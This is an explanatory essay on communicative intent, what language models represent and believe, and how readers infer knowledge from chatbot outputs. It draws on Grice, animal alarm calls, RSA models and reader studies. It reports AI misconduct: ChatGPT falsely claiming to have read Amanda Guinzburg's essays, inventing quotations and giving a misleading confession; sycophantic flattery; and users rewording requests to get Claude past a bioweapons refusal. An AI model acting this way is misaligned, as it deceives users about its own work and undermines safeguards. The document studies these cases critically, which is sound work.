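# Communicative intent in AI outputs and the knowledge that models represent

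## Informing someone, carrying information, and knowing

Communicative intent is a speaker's intention to get an audience to believe or do something, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Most human conversation depends on it. When a neighbour says that the last train has gone, the hearer takes the remark as an attempt to inform, and learns both that the train has gone and that the neighbour believes it has. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences of the same form. Whether a reader may draw the same two conclusions from them depends on distinctions that philosophers and biologists drew before such chatbots existed.

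### Grice's two kinds of meaning

Smoke means fire, and the shout "Fire!" means fire too, but in a different sense. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes the two senses with the examples of spots that mean measles and three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody can add "but he hadn't got measles" without taking back the claim. Three rings can mean that the bus is full even when half the seats are empty, because the conductor made a mistake. Somebody also meant something by the rings, and one can put what he meant in quotation marks, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the first kind natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning. When nonnatural meaning belongs to a particular person on a particular occasion, philosophers usually call it speaker's meaning.

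He reached his conditions for speaker's meaning by trying definitions and watching them fail.

To tell someone something, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in them, but that intention isn't enough. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to form a belief, yet he hasn't told the detective anything. His plan depends on the detective not noticing this intention.

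So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. Grice shows that this is still not enough with the example of Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But seeing the head is enough to convince her, whether or not she recognises his intention, so Herod has let her know that John is dead without telling her.

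The speaker must also intend the audience to form the belief partly because they recognise that he intends them to. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was informing him rather than doodling. Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If somebody blushed automatically whenever he recognised a certain grunt, the grunt would not mean anything in this sense.

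None of this requires a conscious plan, and Grice thought explicit plans were rare in conversation. He thought listeners ordinarily presume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey, and use context to settle doubtful cases. At a fire, for example, they would assume that a man calling for a pump does not want a bicycle pump. In the drawing case, the viewer has to rely on the knowledge and honesty of whoever made the drawing, whereas a photograph can persuade whatever the motives of the person who shows it. Philosophers still dispute whether a language model can have the intentions that Grice lists.

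### Learning from a caller who does not mean to inform

A listener can learn a great deal from a signal that meets none of those conditions. *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2003) reviews the evidence from animal calls. Vervet monkeys give one type of alarm call almost exclusively in response to birds of prey. When they hear it, monkeys on the ground look up or run into a bush, monkeys in a tree look up or climb down, and monkeys already in a bush typically do nothing. A bare reflex would not vary so sensibly with the listener's position, and the simplest explanation is that the listeners have learned from the call that an eagle is nearby.

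An animal's call can inform listeners without the caller intending it to. Adult vervets, for example, don't seem to consider whether an infant is ignorant when they call. Infants often give the eagle alarm to harmless birds such as pigeons, and when an infant gets it right, nearby adults often call as well. Although this resembles teaching, adults add the second call about as often when the first caller was another adult. Seyfarth and Cheney's plainest case is a Panamanian frog whose mating call attracts females and also a frog-eating bat. The bat uses the call to find prey, though the call evolved for other purposes.

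On their account, two quantities determine how much a listener can learn from a call, and neither is defined by anything in the caller's mind. The call's informative value is how much more probable an eagle is when the call sounds than when it does not. Its specificity is how narrow a range of events triggers it. Suricates, a kind of mongoose, give their eagle alarm for only three species of raptor, but they give a general alert call for predators, rival groups, large harmless animals and squabbles within their own group.

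The claim about callers needs qualifying for apes, though the frog and the bat are enough to support the general point. Seyfarth and Cheney allowed that chimpanzees might be an exception, and Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013) strengthened the case in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, an experiment in which wild chimpanzees were shown a model python. Two of the three types of alarm call met criteria that researchers had used to argue that gestures are intentional. For instance, the chimpanzees directed the calls at arriving friends and watched their audience. According to *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* (2022), chimpanzees in a similar experiment were more likely to call when newcomers were unaware of the danger, while sooty mangabeys, which are monkeys, were not. Most of the mangabeys were juveniles, so age may partly explain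 the difference.

### How a language model produces a sentence

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the standard design, the transformer. In outline it works like this:

1. A program cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's version cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".
2. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position.
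3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens (from the noun that "it" refers to, say), and a small network then transforms each vector. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations.
4. From the final vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i, the probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses; lower values concentrate the probability on the leading tokens.
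5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again from the longer text.

The draw in step 5 happens after the network has finished its computation, so two runs on the same input can have identical activations up to that point and still produce different outputs by chance.

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters over billions of steps so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a document. Millière and Buckner point out that nothing in this objective favours truth. The model learns truths indirectly, because it has to learn a lot about the world and about the people who write in order to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue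 the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes separately from what is true. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues documents but does not yet reliably answer the people who use it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings as a numerical score, then adjust the language model's parameters towards responses that score well. This changes the probabilities but leaves the five steps the same. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think post-training mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the base model can write. They are unsure how completely this explains chatbot behaviour.

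### Information, representation and belief

People can learn the capital of France by asking a chatbot. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that this doesn't show that the chatbot knows it. People also learn from dictionaries, and they learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, which carries information about the wildlife without knowing anything.

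To carry information about something in the world, an internal state only has to depend on it statistically. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before it is useful. The paper distinguishes three senses of "representation" in the research literature: a state that carries information, a state whose information the system could use, and a state whose information it does use. It doesn't rank them, since different research projects need different ones. But only the third can explain why a model produced a particular sentence, because a state that has no effect on the output can't help explain it.

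*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evidence that a model uses information it represents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a group of internal features that represented Texas, suppressed it, and switched on the features for California that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model's output became "Sacramento". A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, could have shown that "Texas" was present, but the swap was needed to show that the answer depended on it. The researchers' tracing method succeeded in this example, but they estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

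A representation, unlike a measles spot, can also be wrong. For example, a state in the brain might respond both to faces and to electric sockets that look like faces. If we treat the state only as a carrier of information, it correctly signals "face or socket". Its response to a socket counts as a mistaken "face" only if the system has the job of finding people or acts as though a person were there. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes both use and this capacity for error in its definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the capacity for error out of its criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. Either way, researchers have to establish what a state does before they can call it false.

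Belief requires more than representing something. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but if he believes it, his belief is defective. Hofweber and colleagues hold that belief differs from other representations because truth is its standard of correctness. They argue that a base model therefore has no beliefs, even if it has a detailed internal picture of the world, because that picture only has to help predict text, and a false picture that predicted better would serve that purpose. Post-training that rewards truthful answers could change this conclusion. But human ratings also reward other things, such as being agreeable, so it is hard to say which standard any given state has acquired.

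Experiments can use a less demanding notion of belief, in which a model believes something if some state of the model tracks what it treats as true across different tasks. This notion implies nothing about consciousness. Models can fail to meet even this standard. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. The researchers got these reports by asking separate questions, so the cases show that the model could report the information when asked, but not that it used the information when choosing its move.

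A single answer also doesn't determine the belief behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that a model can reach the same prediction from a record of 64 observations or from a summary of the counts. An ideal reasoner would hold the same belief in both cases, and that belief would be equally hard to overturn. Testing whether this is true of a model requires giving it new evidence and measuring how far its prediction moves.

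### One sentence, five origins

The sentence "The Sun goes round the Earth" is false wherever it appears, including in a language model's output. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's words have their ordinary meaning whether or not the chatbot means anything by them. What the sentence shows about the model is a separate question, and the biologists' measure for alarm calls applies to it. Here, the measure compares how probable the sentence would be from a model that treats the old astronomy as true with how probable it would be from one that treats the modern astronomy as true. The closer the two probabilities are, the less the sentence shows about which astronomy the model treats as true.

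After processing two pages of a medieval treatise on the heavens, a base model might output "The sun moves around the earth." The sentence is a good continuation because the treatise's author might well have written it. A model trained on modern astronomy would give it a high probability here, and so would a model trained only on books older than Copernicus. The output therefore shows that the model carries information about what such treatises tend to say, but it shows almost nothing about which body the model treats as moving.

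A plain question to a post-trained assistant ("Which goes round the other, the Earth or the Sun?") is much more revealing. No role or document calls for the old answer that the Sun goes round the Earth, so a model that treats modern astronomy as true should very rarely give it. If the model does give it, that is evidence, though not conclusive, of an error in what it treats as true. The user may have hinted at the wrong answer earlier, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that human raters often prefer responses that back up a mistaken user. The error may also be confined to this wording. If the same model explains the length of the year by the Earth's orbit, its statements conflict, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to decide which one to count. An animal's actions help to show what it believes, but there is no obvious rule for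 choosing between contradictory statements from a model that only produces text.

If the user asks the assistant to speak as Aristotle, the sentence is correct for the part. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list pretence and quotation among the things chatbots appear to do with text besides asserting, and they observe that falsehoods worry people less when the prompt asked for fiction. A reader can learn something true about Aristotle's cosmology from this output. As with the treatise, the output doesn't show what the model itself represents about astronomy, so it would be a mistake to count it as ignorance. A first check is to ask again outside the role. Experiments on role-play also compare the answer with the model's internal states.

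If a model is told to answer falsely and outputs "The Sun goes round the Earth", that is some evidence that it has the right answer, because a model that treated the old astronomy as true and followed the instruction would output "The Earth goes round the Sun". The evidence is weak, since a model with no information would pick the false option half the time, and a model that ignored the instruction and had its astronomy wrong would produce the same words. A test of twenty two-way questions gives far stronger evidence. Pure guessing would give the false option on all twenty about once in a million attempts, so a model that does this almost certainly carries information about which answers are true.

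The last origin is bad luck in sampling. Suppose the assistant's reply to the plain question begins with "The", and the model then gives "Earth" a probability of 98% and "Sun" 2% (invented figures, with every other token ignored). At a temperature of 1, one reply in fifty continues with "Sun". That word becomes part of the input, and "goes round the Earth" may then be the most natural way to finish the sentence. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting Okcu and colleagues used in their maze, the odds against "Sun" rise from 49 to 1 to about 260 to 1, though the network is unchanged. The sentence therefore shows little more than that the model gave these words some probability. One can distinguish such a slip from a settled error by asking the question a few hundred times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities directly.

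## How readers infer a speaker, and the errors about knowledge that follow

Most chatbot users see one answer to their question. They don't ask the same question a few hundred times or read the model's output probabilities, so they judge the answer as they would a neighbour's remark, by inferring the speaker's state of mind from the words. The Rational Speech Act framework (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes this reasoning mathematically. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) express the framework in three formulas and use it to study why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd.

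### From the words back to the speaker

Suppose a neighbour says "Some of the trains are late." Either all of them are late or only some are, and before the remark the two seem equally likely. A literal listener considers only whether the words are true:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here u is the utterance and s is a possible state of affairs. P(s) is the probability of s before the utterance, and L₀(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives s afterwards. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means the listener rescales the results to add up to 1. "Some of the trains are late" is true in both states, so the literal listener still gives each state a probability of 50%.

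The speaker chooses her words with this listener in mind:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(log L₀(s | u))

S₁(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in state s says u. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so this is proportional to the probability that the literal listener gives the true state after hearing u. The longer notation leaves room for further terms inside the brackets. If all the trains are late, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so the speaker says "some" one time in three. If only some are late, "all" would be false, so she always says "some".

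A pragmatic listener reasons back from the words to the state:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

L₁(s | u) is the probability that this listener gives to s after hearing u. For "some", the two states have weights of 1 and 1/3, so the listener is 75% sure that only some of the trains are late. The literal listener heard the same words and learned nothing about which state was true. The difference comes entirely from this listener's assumption about how the speaker chooses her words.

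The state can also include what the speaker believes or has evidence for. To add this, Zheng and colleagues change the formula for the speaker, replacing whether an utterance is true with whether the act she is performing permits it. Someone who asserts that it is raining should believe it or have evidence for it, but a pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet only has to say what is on the page. A listener who mistakes the reading for an assertion will infer, without support, that the pupil believes it is raining.

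### The same words from two sources

A reader can apply the listener's formula to a chatbot without deciding whether it chooses its words. As with an alarm call, the reader only needs to know how often the words occur in each state. For example, the two states could be that the source knows the answer to a question and that it doesn't, and the words could be an answer that expresses no doubt. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

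The reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the source knows. When it knows, it states an answer flatly 90% of the time. Suppose that it also does so 20% of the time when it doesn't know, as a careful colleague might. After a flat answer, the probability that the source knows is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%.

Now suppose that the source states an answer flatly 85% of the time when it doesn't know. The probability becomes

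(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 51%.

The words and the starting probability are the same in both cases, and only the assumed source differs. A reader who mistakes the second source for the first will be about 30 percentage points too confident that the second source knows.

An audit of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), reports figures close to the second case. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 on 118 of 123 answers. The counts imply that it did so for 96 of its 97 right answers and 22 (85%) of its 26 wrong ones. A reader who saw such a score could therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the answer was right only from 79% to 81%. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers that included a confidence score had one of at least 80.

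These rates depend on the task as well as the model. When researchers asked models to pick out AI-generated portraits, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). So a reader who knows which model wrote an answer may still not know how reliable the model's confidence is on that question.

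### How far readers treat a chatbot as a person

Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into follow-up questions. Stone and Stojnić recount that users who answered with open-ended reflections still felt they were talking to a sympathetic person. Douglas Hofstadter later named this the ELIZA effect, in which people believe that a system that uses language has far more complicated processes and abilities than it does. In the framework's terms, they fill in the speaker's formula with a human being.

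Readers only partly infer a speaker's intentions, at least when they believe that a machine wrote the words. Rao, Wu and Cai (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written dialogues. They told 30 participants that both parties were human and the other 29 that the replies came from an AI companion, though the researchers had scripted everything. In one dialogue, a person says they ate fried chicken all day, and the reply praises how healthily they eat. Since the literal meaning doesn't fit, the reader has to decide whether the reply is ironic or the other party has misunderstood.

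Participants who thought the replies were human classed them as irony 842 times and as misunderstanding 177 times. For replies they attributed to an AI, the counts were 634 and 455. Irony was still the most common reading, but the AI label made participants much more likely to see a reply as an unintended error. When they read a reply as ironic, the label made no significant difference to whether they found it sarcastic or humorous.

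Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) as participants read the key adjective, and compared the response after an ironic set-up with the response after a literal one, such as eating salad all day. Between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, the two responses differed by 0.50 microvolts for replies labelled human and 0.21 for those labelled AI. Between 450 and 900 milliseconds, they differed by 0.62 and 0.35 microvolts respectively. The researchers link the later response to the effort of recovering an intended meaning, and conclude that people only partly attribute intentions to an AI.

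The participants' choices support that conclusion better than the brain recordings do, because a smaller brain response is interpreted in two different ways. In one comparison, it is taken to mean less attribution of intent. But among participants with the AI label, those who rated AI as more sincere or trustworthy also had a smaller late response to irony, which Rao and colleagues interpret as easier comprehension. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the choices too, since some scripted replies may have seemed unnatural, and participants may have been more willing to call an odd reply a misunderstanding when it came from an AI. Participants were also reading other people's conversations, and people may be less detached when a chatbot is praising their own work.

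### Guinzburg's essays

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić go through the conversation step by step. When she asked how it would know which essays were strongest, the output was "I'll know by reading them", followed by a list of the qualities an editor would look for. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "stunning" and praised its emotional clarity.

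If a human editor had written this praise, Guinzburg could reasonably have concluded that the editor had read the essay. Few editors would describe the tone of a piece they hadn't opened, because the author could easily tell. But ChatGPT was likely to produce such praise whether or not it had received the essay's text, and post-training, which tends to reward agreeable responses, had probably made the praise even more likely. The praise was therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT had processed the essay.

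Guinzburg eventually grew suspicious and asked whether the model was really reading her essays, since its response to the last one hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. The reply was that it was reading "every word", and that the Madonna line had stuck with it, as had a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". These specifics made the reply look more convincing, but Guinzburg had supplied both topics in her question, and the quoted phrase wasn't in her essay. Asking about a detail she hadn't mentioned would have been a better test.

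After she pointed this out, ChatGPT gave what it called a full and honest response, saying that it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had failed to retrieve one from Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium essays either. Like the praise, the confession was weak evidence, because an apology with a plausible explanation was a likely continuation of an angry message whatever had happened. The invented quotation is much better evidence that the model lacked the text.

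Gary Marcus, in *LLMs* (2025), also thinks that the model probably never opened the links. He expected newer models that could open web pages, such as OpenAI's o3, to do better in this kind of conversation, though he thought they would still make things up. Invented quotations have continued to reach print. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the publisher Mediahuis suspended the journalist Peter Vandermeersch over his unchecked use of AI, and that 15 of his 53 newsletter posts contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes. When a person quotes someone directly, it suggests that they have seen or heard the original, but a language model can produce a quotation from only a name and a topic.

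### How well readers judge a model's answers

Guinzburg could check the quotations because she had written the essays. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people who mostly could not check the answers they saw. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

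The researchers first measured each model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they read the probability the model gave its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true". They then asked the model to explain its answer and showed the question and the explanation to participants, who estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

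The results use two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups; lower is better.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
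|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With the default explanations, readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished the two far better, so the models had information about the reliability of their answers that the explanations did not convey. Readers were also much too confident on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85% on a larger trivia sample but 63% on the questions that readers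 saw. The choice of questions would not by itself explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models express low, medium or high confidence in explanations of different lengths. "I am not sure" lowered readers' estimates and "I am sure" raised them. Longer explanations also raised them, but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

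The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. They chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be in use. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with default explanations. Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers more often, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

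All three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer studies give a more mixed picture of readers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in an AI's answers at 3.41 out of 5 and their confidence in their own at 4.21, so they weren't simply deferring to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in which the assistant's errors were deliberate. People adjusted their trust to the assistant's accuracy when they received feedback on its answers. With feedback, a reader can learn how often the assistant is wrong when it sounds sure, and that rate made the difference between 82% and 51% above. Outside a laboratory, people often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether it was right.

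### Four mistaken conclusions

A reader who assumes the wrong kind of source can mistakenly conclude that a false output means ignorance, a true output means knowledge, a fluent explanation means the answer is well founded, or a refusal means a lack of knowledge.

Readers can't infer that a model is ignorant from a false output if something other than the model's information prompted the falsehood, such as a role, an instruction, or an ordinary conversation. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Suppose a user asks for a date, gets the right one, replies "I don't think that's right", and then gets a wrong one. If the model often gives way even when it has the right answer, the second reply is weak evidence of what it knows. The first reply is better evidence because it came before the user applied any pressure.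 A reader might still naturally conclude that the model never knew the date, because a person who was sure of it would probably have defended it.

A true output doesn't show that the model knew the answer either, because it may have guessed. GPT-3.5 chose the right option on 55% of the four-option questions that Steyvers and colleagues sampled. If it had either known each answer or guessed at random, it would have known 40% of the answers and guessed another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its right answers would have been luck. Real models fall between knowing and guessing at random, but a single right answer doesn't show where. The user may also have supplied the answer, as Guinzburg did when she mentioned Madonna and Instagram.

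A person who can explain an answer usually has reasons for it, but readers can't safely use a model's explanation to rule out a lucky guess. Steyvers and colleagues prompted the model to justify an answer that was already set, so every answer got a justification, whether it was right or wrong. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 cited the conservation of momentum in support of this answer when told to be sure, and as a reason for doubt when told to be unsure.

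Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why unprompted explanations also sound too sure. The first is that human raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and post-training reproduces that preference. The second is that once an answer is part of the text, the most likely continuation may be one that supports it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect readers' trust in a model's answers. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and paid participants for each answer they judged correctly. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (the latter inferred from the published figures). Those who also saw a justification after each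 answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Showing the reasoning text that the model had generated before answering had a similar effect. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That may be slightly too strong, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, though with 25 people in each group a difference of a few points means little.

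Showing participants arguments both for and against the answer worked better. They accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones, and this was the only condition in which acceptance clearly rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. A model can generate an argument for almost any answer, so the existence of one is very little evidence that the answer is right, but a reader who sees both sides can compare their quality. The reader still has to notice what is wrong with an argument. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers who missed an error in a chain of reasoning trusted the model about as much as readers of a sound chain did, and missing steps were the hardest errors to detect.

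Readers can also be too quick to conclude that a model doesn't know an answer because it doesn't give one. In the illustrative calculation, when the careful source that rarely bluffs doesn't state an answer flatly, there is only an 11% chance that it knows the answer. The chance is 40% for the source that states answers flatly 85% of the time when it doesn't know, because that source expresses doubt almost as often when it knows as when it doesn't.

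An instruction can remove even that evidence. The researchers' low-confidence prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to express uncertainty, and it output "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" about the carts, although A was correct and the model had already selected it. Refusals can be equally uninformative. Marcus notes that Anthropic had instructed Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, but users could still get it to help. If rewording a request is enough to obtain the information, the earlier refusal came from the instruction, not from a gap in the knowledge the model represents.

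## Do AI systems intend to communicate?

All four of these mistakes treat a chatbot's answer as somebody's attempt to tell the reader something. If chatbots did intend to inform people, readers could keep some of their ordinary habits, such as inferring that a source believes what it plainly states. They would only have to watch for error, pretence and lies, as they do with people. Many researchers think chatbots have no such intention, while others think they do, or that some part of them does.

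It matters which part of an AI system is said to have an intention. The intention might belong to the model, meaning the trained network, regardless of what it is writing. It might belong only to a character that the model writes, as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor playing him. Or "the model intends" might just be a convenient way to describe outputs that have some other explanation.

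### The case against

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from a definition. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and intentions:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how expressions relate to intents, however good it becomes at prediction.

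Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistics alone, and then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages, and A may well accept it. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller think the earlier conversation worked only because A assumed that whoever writes English has communicative intents, and so read intents into the octopus's replies.

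Bender and Koller put the same plea to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants respond sensibly to such pleas, so this test would no longer reveal a lack of communicative intent. The octopus also has intentions, since it is lonely and wants A to take it for B, but it doesn't understand the words it uses. A system could likewise try to affect its audience without understanding its words, so the story doesn't settle whether language models have intentions.

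Bender's later post *Stochastic Parrots* repeats a claim she and other colleagues made directly in 2021, that a model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They argue that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a person and a program that give the same answer to a question. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking him something, that she will hear his answer and that it will affect what she believes, and he has some idea of what she wants to know. BOT, a simple question-answering program, produces its answer by adding Alice's question to the end of a sample dialogue between a user and a clever AI agent and having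 a language model continue the dialogue. Shanahan argues that BOT doesn't know that a person asked the question or will read the answer.

He adds that predicting a sentence is different from knowing what it says. A model may register that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but it also registers that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

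Together, these arguments amount to the following:

1. To intend to inform someone, a system must represent an audience and aim to affect what that audience believes.
2. Next-word prediction trains a system to produce likely text, not to affect an audience.
3. Nothing else about the system gives it such an aim.
4. So the system doesn't intend to inform anyone.

The opening premise asks for less than Grice did, since it doesn't require the audience to recognise the intention.

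Shanahan's nursery rhyme shows that knowing which word comes next isn't the same as knowing geography, but it doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of geography. A model that represented where countries lie could predict text about them in many more wordings, and in the experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", the model used a represented fact about a place to predict text. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. His more serious objection is that having beliefs requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from the world, which a bare network cannot do.

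### What carries over to assistants and agents

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and BOT is such a model prompted with a sample dialogue. Most people now use systems trained to do more than predict text.

Post-training takes an audience into account, because it adjusts the model to people's rankings of its responses. Shanahan thought this changed little. He imagines a controversial politician called Boris Frump. Before post-training, someone who gives the model the prompt "Boris Frump is a" is in effect asking which words are likely to come next. Afterwards, they are asking which of the likely words "users and raters would most approve of". But approval is an effect on a reader, so training no longer ignores the audience.

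This still doesn't show that the network aims at approval. The Panamanian frog's mating call evolved because of its effect on females, but that doesn't mean the frog intends to affect them. Approving of an answer is also different from being informed by it, because a rater may like an answer that misleads her.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, raise further doubts about the argument. Shanahan distinguishes the network from the larger system around it, and thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He discusses SayCan, a robot controller in which a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a perception module judged which were feasible. He considers its use of language too limited to compare with a person's. An agent that searches the web, runs a program, reads the error message and emails a colleague about it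 can do far more. Shanahan thinks that whether a system built on a language model could have intentions depends on how the system works, so his argument about BOT leaves the question open for such an agent. Answering it would require finding out whether anything in the agent represents the colleague and what she will learn from the email.

### Intentions inside the model

A network may also learn things that its training objective doesn't mention. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that to predict text well, a model has to infer something about whoever wrote it. In his picture, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms a communicative intention I, and expresses it in an utterance U:

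(B, D) → I → U

A language model is given only the text, not the author's state of mind. But if a passage begins by arguing that rutabagas are sentient, the best guess about what comes next depends on what else such an author would believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the generated text as a real author's state of mind would.

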